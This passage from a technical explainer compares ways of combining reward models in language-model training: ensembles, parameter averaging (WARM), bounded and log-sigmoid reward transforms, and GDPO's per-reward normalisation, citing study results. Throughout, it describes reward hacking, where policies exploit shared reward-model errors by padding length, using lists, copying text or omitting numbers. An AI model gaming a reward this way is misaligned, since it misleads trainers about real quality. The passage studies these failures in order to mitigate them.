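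A *reward-model ensemble* combines the scores of several such candidates. This resembles the box and the camera, except that the chatbot need not have any hypotheses about its reward. The trainer holds the candidates, averages their scores and trains the chatbot on the result. The mean-reward theorem still applies when there is a KL penalty, because the penalty is the same for every candidate. The credences are usually equal by convention, not because of evidence. Another difference is that, after training, researchers can score the outputs with a stronger judge, such as a larger reward model, which an agent acting on its own candidates can't do. However, the judge is also only a proxy for the true objective.

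Preference data fix the scale of the scores but not their zero. Multiplying every score by ten would predict nearly unanimous raters, which fits the data badly wherever raters disagree, but adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes no prediction. As in the lava experiment, this arbitrary zero can change a worst-case choice but not one based on the average. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The scale reflects how consistently raters agree, not how much an improvement matters. An answer that everyone prefers because it avoids a spelling mistake can get a bigger lead than an answer with a safety warning that only two thirds of raters notice.

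### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. The trainer can take their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus λ times their variance. The invented scores below show how the rules differ, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
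|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

The mean selects B because one reward model scores it very highly, an example of swamping within an ensemble. If scores were capped at 2, B's mean would fall to 0.8 and the mean too would select A.

Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters so that they had a true reward they could measure. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices between answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble combined five of the smaller models, which differed only in their random seeds. The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

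With best-of-n sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%). When the labels were noisy, the true score of the answers chosen using the ensemble's mean began to fall as n rose towards 12,500. This didn't happen with the minimum or the variance penalty.

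Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced this decline but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores for the policy's outputs grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. One would expect this if the policy was finding answers that a few members overrate.

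Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found less reason for caution. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall. Label noise can't fully explain the difference, because human raters disagree too. One likely reason is that they drew at most 64 outputs per prompt rather than 12,500, so they were much less likely to select an output because of an outlying score.

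Whether the ensemble's members were pretrained separately mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries chosen by the mean score beat the starting model's summaries 87.3% of the time if the members shared a pretrained copy, and 90% of the time if each had its own. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. A bigger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons. When Eisenstein and colleagues switched to a judge that was not trained on those preferences, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning lowered the win rate, so the first judge's win rates were probably too high.

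Pretraining five language models is expensive, and even five fine-tuned ones take extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. A design in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) needs less of both because several output layers share one network, and it takes the minimum of their scores. But sharing a network may weaken the protection against reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built by fine-tuning small add-on matrices resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers.

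### Errors that every member shares

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five reward hacks that their ensembles did not prevent, even when every member had its own pretrained copy:

- Chatbots trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of answers had this format, whether raters had preferred them or not.
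- Summaries trained on general quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

A little algebra explains why no way of combining the scores helps. Write member i's score for an answer as

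R(y) + b(y) + e_i(y),

where R is the true reward, b is an error that all members make, and e_i is an error peculiar to member i. The mean is R + b plus the average of the e_i. The minimum is R + b plus the smallest e_i. The variance depends only on the e_i, so the penalty for disagreement doesn't respond to b at all. Adding members shrinks the average of the individual errors and leaves b untouched. If half of the error variance is shared, for example, an average over five members still has 60% of a single member's error variance, and no number of members can bring it below 50%.

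In this situation the correct reward model is not among the candidates. The earlier regret guarantees cover only candidates with some credence, so they do not apply to the correct one, however the trainer sets the weights. The candidates also overrate some of the same outputs, unlike the proxies in the five-output example, and a strong optimiser will favour those outputs.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles express uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad answers, but too little for examples far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards those distant examples, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Some shared errors may also come from the raters, because every member learns to predict what raters choose, which corresponds to the number in the camera's picture. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking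 in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that training on human feedback can make incorrect answers more convincing. If raters believe a wrong answer, five reward models trained on their choices will tend to score it highly, so the models' agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the reward models themselves. If φ_i lists the parameters of reward model i, they build a single network with parameters

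φ = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M)/M.

A reward model made by averaging the members' parameters takes no more computation to run than a single member. Because neural networks are nonlinear, its score usually differs from the average of the members' scores, so the mean-reward theorem doesn't strictly apply. The members must also start from the same pretrained network, because averaging the parameters of networks trained separately from scratch doesn't work. The method therefore can't combine separately pretrained members, the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

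Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to show why the two averages differ. Suppose a training run learns to use a certain feature of the text with probability p. With many runs, the average of the scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, but the averaged network gives it a weight proportional to p², because averaging scales down both the part of the network that detects the feature and the part that scores it. A feature that 90% of runs learn would then outweigh one that 20% learn by about 20 to 1, instead of 4.5 to 1. Parameter averaging therefore suppresses features that few runs learn. But if every run learns to reward length, p is 1 and neither average reduces its influence. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method is likely to copy such a bias.

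They tested the prediction by swapping 25% of the training labels. The averaged network fitted the swapped labels less closely than the score ensemble did. It was also more accurate on summaries from new sources, but only by a fraction of a percentage point.

The effect on a trained policy was much larger. When a large language model compared summaries of Reddit posts, a policy trained on an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single reward model. The same large model had supplied the preference labels, so its preferences were the true reward by construction. Averaging ten reward models delayed the decline from reward hacking but didn't raise the peak. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, an ensemble that averaged the scores of two reward models lost to an average of two sets of parameters. These experiments included no larger score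 ensembles, so they don't show how much of the advantage of six or ten members comes from averaging parameters.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the reward models as they are but change the scores before adding them. They replace each score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The formula follows from a definition of what training should achieve:

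1. Call an answer good if raters would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref).
2. The aim is for the chatbot to answer as the starting model would if it gave only good answers. The probability of each answer should then be proportional to its starting probability times its probability of being good.
3. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1 ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^u, then rescales.
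4. The two match if e^u is the probability of being good, so u is the logarithm of that probability.

The transformation limits the gain from very high scores. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10 with raw scores, but by only 1.01 with transformed scores. The smaller shift is safer because the reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such good answers.

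Adding transformed scores works like a logical "and", because the sum of the logarithms of two probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If an answer's chance of being judged helpful is independent of its chance of being judged harmless, that product is the probability that it is both. If one answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 and another has 0.45 and 0.99, their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. The products are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed scores favour the balanced answer. The formula resembles the Nash product, but it takes the logarithm for each answer separately, so choosing at random between a helpful but harmful answer and a harmless but useless one doesn't count as a compromise.

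Multiplying probabilities suits several properties that are all desirable, but not rival hypotheses about a single reward. Suppose two reward models are equally likely to be the correct one. One gives answer A a 0.99 probability of being good and the other gives it 0.10, while both give answer B 0.5. The chance that A is good is the average, 0.545, which is higher than B's 0.5. The product favours B by 0.25 to 0.099, because it measures whether an answer is good under both models.

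The transformed score can't rise above 0, but it has no lower limit, and far below the reference it almost equals r − r_ref. If one reward model scores an answer 20 points below its reference, the answer loses about as much as it could gain by going from an even chance to certainty on 29 other properties. This makes sense when an answer must have every property, since one unacceptable flaw should then rule it out. But a single mistaken low score can also rule out a good answer. If the weights are credences, a reward model with little credence can again swamp the others, this time by giving a very low score. A reward model with a credence of 0.01 and a score 100 points below its reference lowers the sum by 1, while the other 99% of the credence can add at most 0.69 by moving from an even chance to certainty.

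Wang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots trained to be helpful, harmless or both. In the combined task, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. At every level of KL divergence, transformed scores produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw scores. The transformation also reduced the chatbots' use of two shortcuts, lists and advice to consult a professional. This definition of a win suits a method designed to satisfy both properties at once, so the advantage might be smaller on a measure that lets one property make up for the other. Of the transformation's two steps, subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, and taking the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse.

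### Rewards with an upper and a lower bound

Fu and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward, not its logarithm. Their method, called *Preference as Reward* (PAR), averages σ(r − r_ref) over one or more reference answers, which gives a number between 0 and 1. They compared it with other methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and having DeepSeek-V3 judge its answers against those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement, and these figures correct for answer length:

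| Method | What the policy is trained on | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | r | 0.1% |
| Clipping | r, kept within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% |
| WARM | score from the averaged parameters of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Min-max | r, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref), averaged over reference answers | 70.8% |

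The log-sigmoid method prevented the collapse that raw scores caused but didn't beat the starting model on this benchmark. On MT-Bench, it scored 4.82 points, above the starting model's 4.56 and slightly above WARM's 4.73. PAR scored highest on both benchmarks, with 5.06 points on MT-Bench.

Clipping also has an upper and a lower bound, yet it failed completely. A plausible reason is that its bounds move. As the policy finds answers with higher raw scores, the running mean rises, which raises the ceiling. Fu and colleagues found that a fixed ceiling on the raw score did reduce reward hacking, and PAR's reference scores also stay fixed during training.

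These results support bounded rewards, but not as a way to stop one reward model from outweighing the others in an average, because every method in the table except WARM uses only one reward model. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the effect on the *critic*, a network that predicts future reward during training and learns badly when rewards are huge. Consistent with this, PAR helped less with a training algorithm that has no critic. It also made little difference on Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse without it, and raised the best win rate reached during training only slightly. For best-of-n sampling with one reward model, the transformation can't help, because it doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

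### Training on several rewards that all matter

Developers often train on several rewards because they want an answer to be right, short and properly formatted, and the weights reflect how much each quality matters rather than how likely each reward is to be correct. Armstrong's equivalence implies that a plain weighted average treats such weights and credences alike if nothing more can be learned. In other cases the difference matters. If one member of an ensemble predicts new human choices better than the others, its credence should rise, but discovering which reward is easier to predict gives developers no reason to care more about brevity. Penalising disagreement makes sense for an ensemble, where it suggests that an estimate is wrong, but rewards for correctness and brevity can disagree about a correct answer that is too long without either being mistaken.

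The mix of data used to train a reward model can act as a weight, even without an explicit weight in a formula. Wang and colleagues describe how Bai and colleagues, who built Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, trained one reward model on both kinds of preference. The resulting chatbot exploited the harmlessness part of the reward, so they changed the proportion of helpfulness data.

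A common method for training on several rewards is to add them up and apply *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean from each answer's total reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each answer. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first answer fails both. The second answer gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

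Their alternative, developed at NVIDIA, normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then rescales across the whole batch of questions. Before the rescaling, passing one test gives an advantage of 0.71 and passing both gives 1.41. This is a narrow form of variance normalisation, with a new scale for every question, so a reward's influence depends on how rarely answers earn it. In a group of 16, a passing answer gets an advantage of 3.75 if it's the only one to pass, and 0.97 if half the group passes. The effective weights change from question to question and as the policy improves, so the policy isn't maximising any fixed weighted average.

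GDPO improved on GRPO, though mostly by modest amounts. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With GDPO, average accuracy was 32.8% and 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a variant they say DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model. Its accuracy on the same task was 29.3%, and none of its outputs had the correct format.

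Another 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on competition mathematics, with rewards for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). On problems from the AIME contest, it scored 29.8% before this training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO thus left accuracy almost unchanged while reducing the share of answers over the limit from 91.5% to 6.5%. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO for answering questions with a search engine, in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), and for improving image prompts, in *APE* (2026).

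Changing the importance weights had surprisingly little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by less than 1.5 percentage points under either algorithm, and not consistently in the expected direction. It clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals, since a model can learn to write short answers much faster than to solve hard problems.

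The way GRPO normalises rewards may be a further reason. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. The weight on length then multiplies both the differences in reward and the standard deviation they are divided by, so it cancels out, and a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

Liu and colleagues got better control by giving the length reward only to correct answers. No weighted sum of the original two rewards can reproduce this rule, because a short wrong answer earns nothing under it. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this rule, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as a developer would expect.
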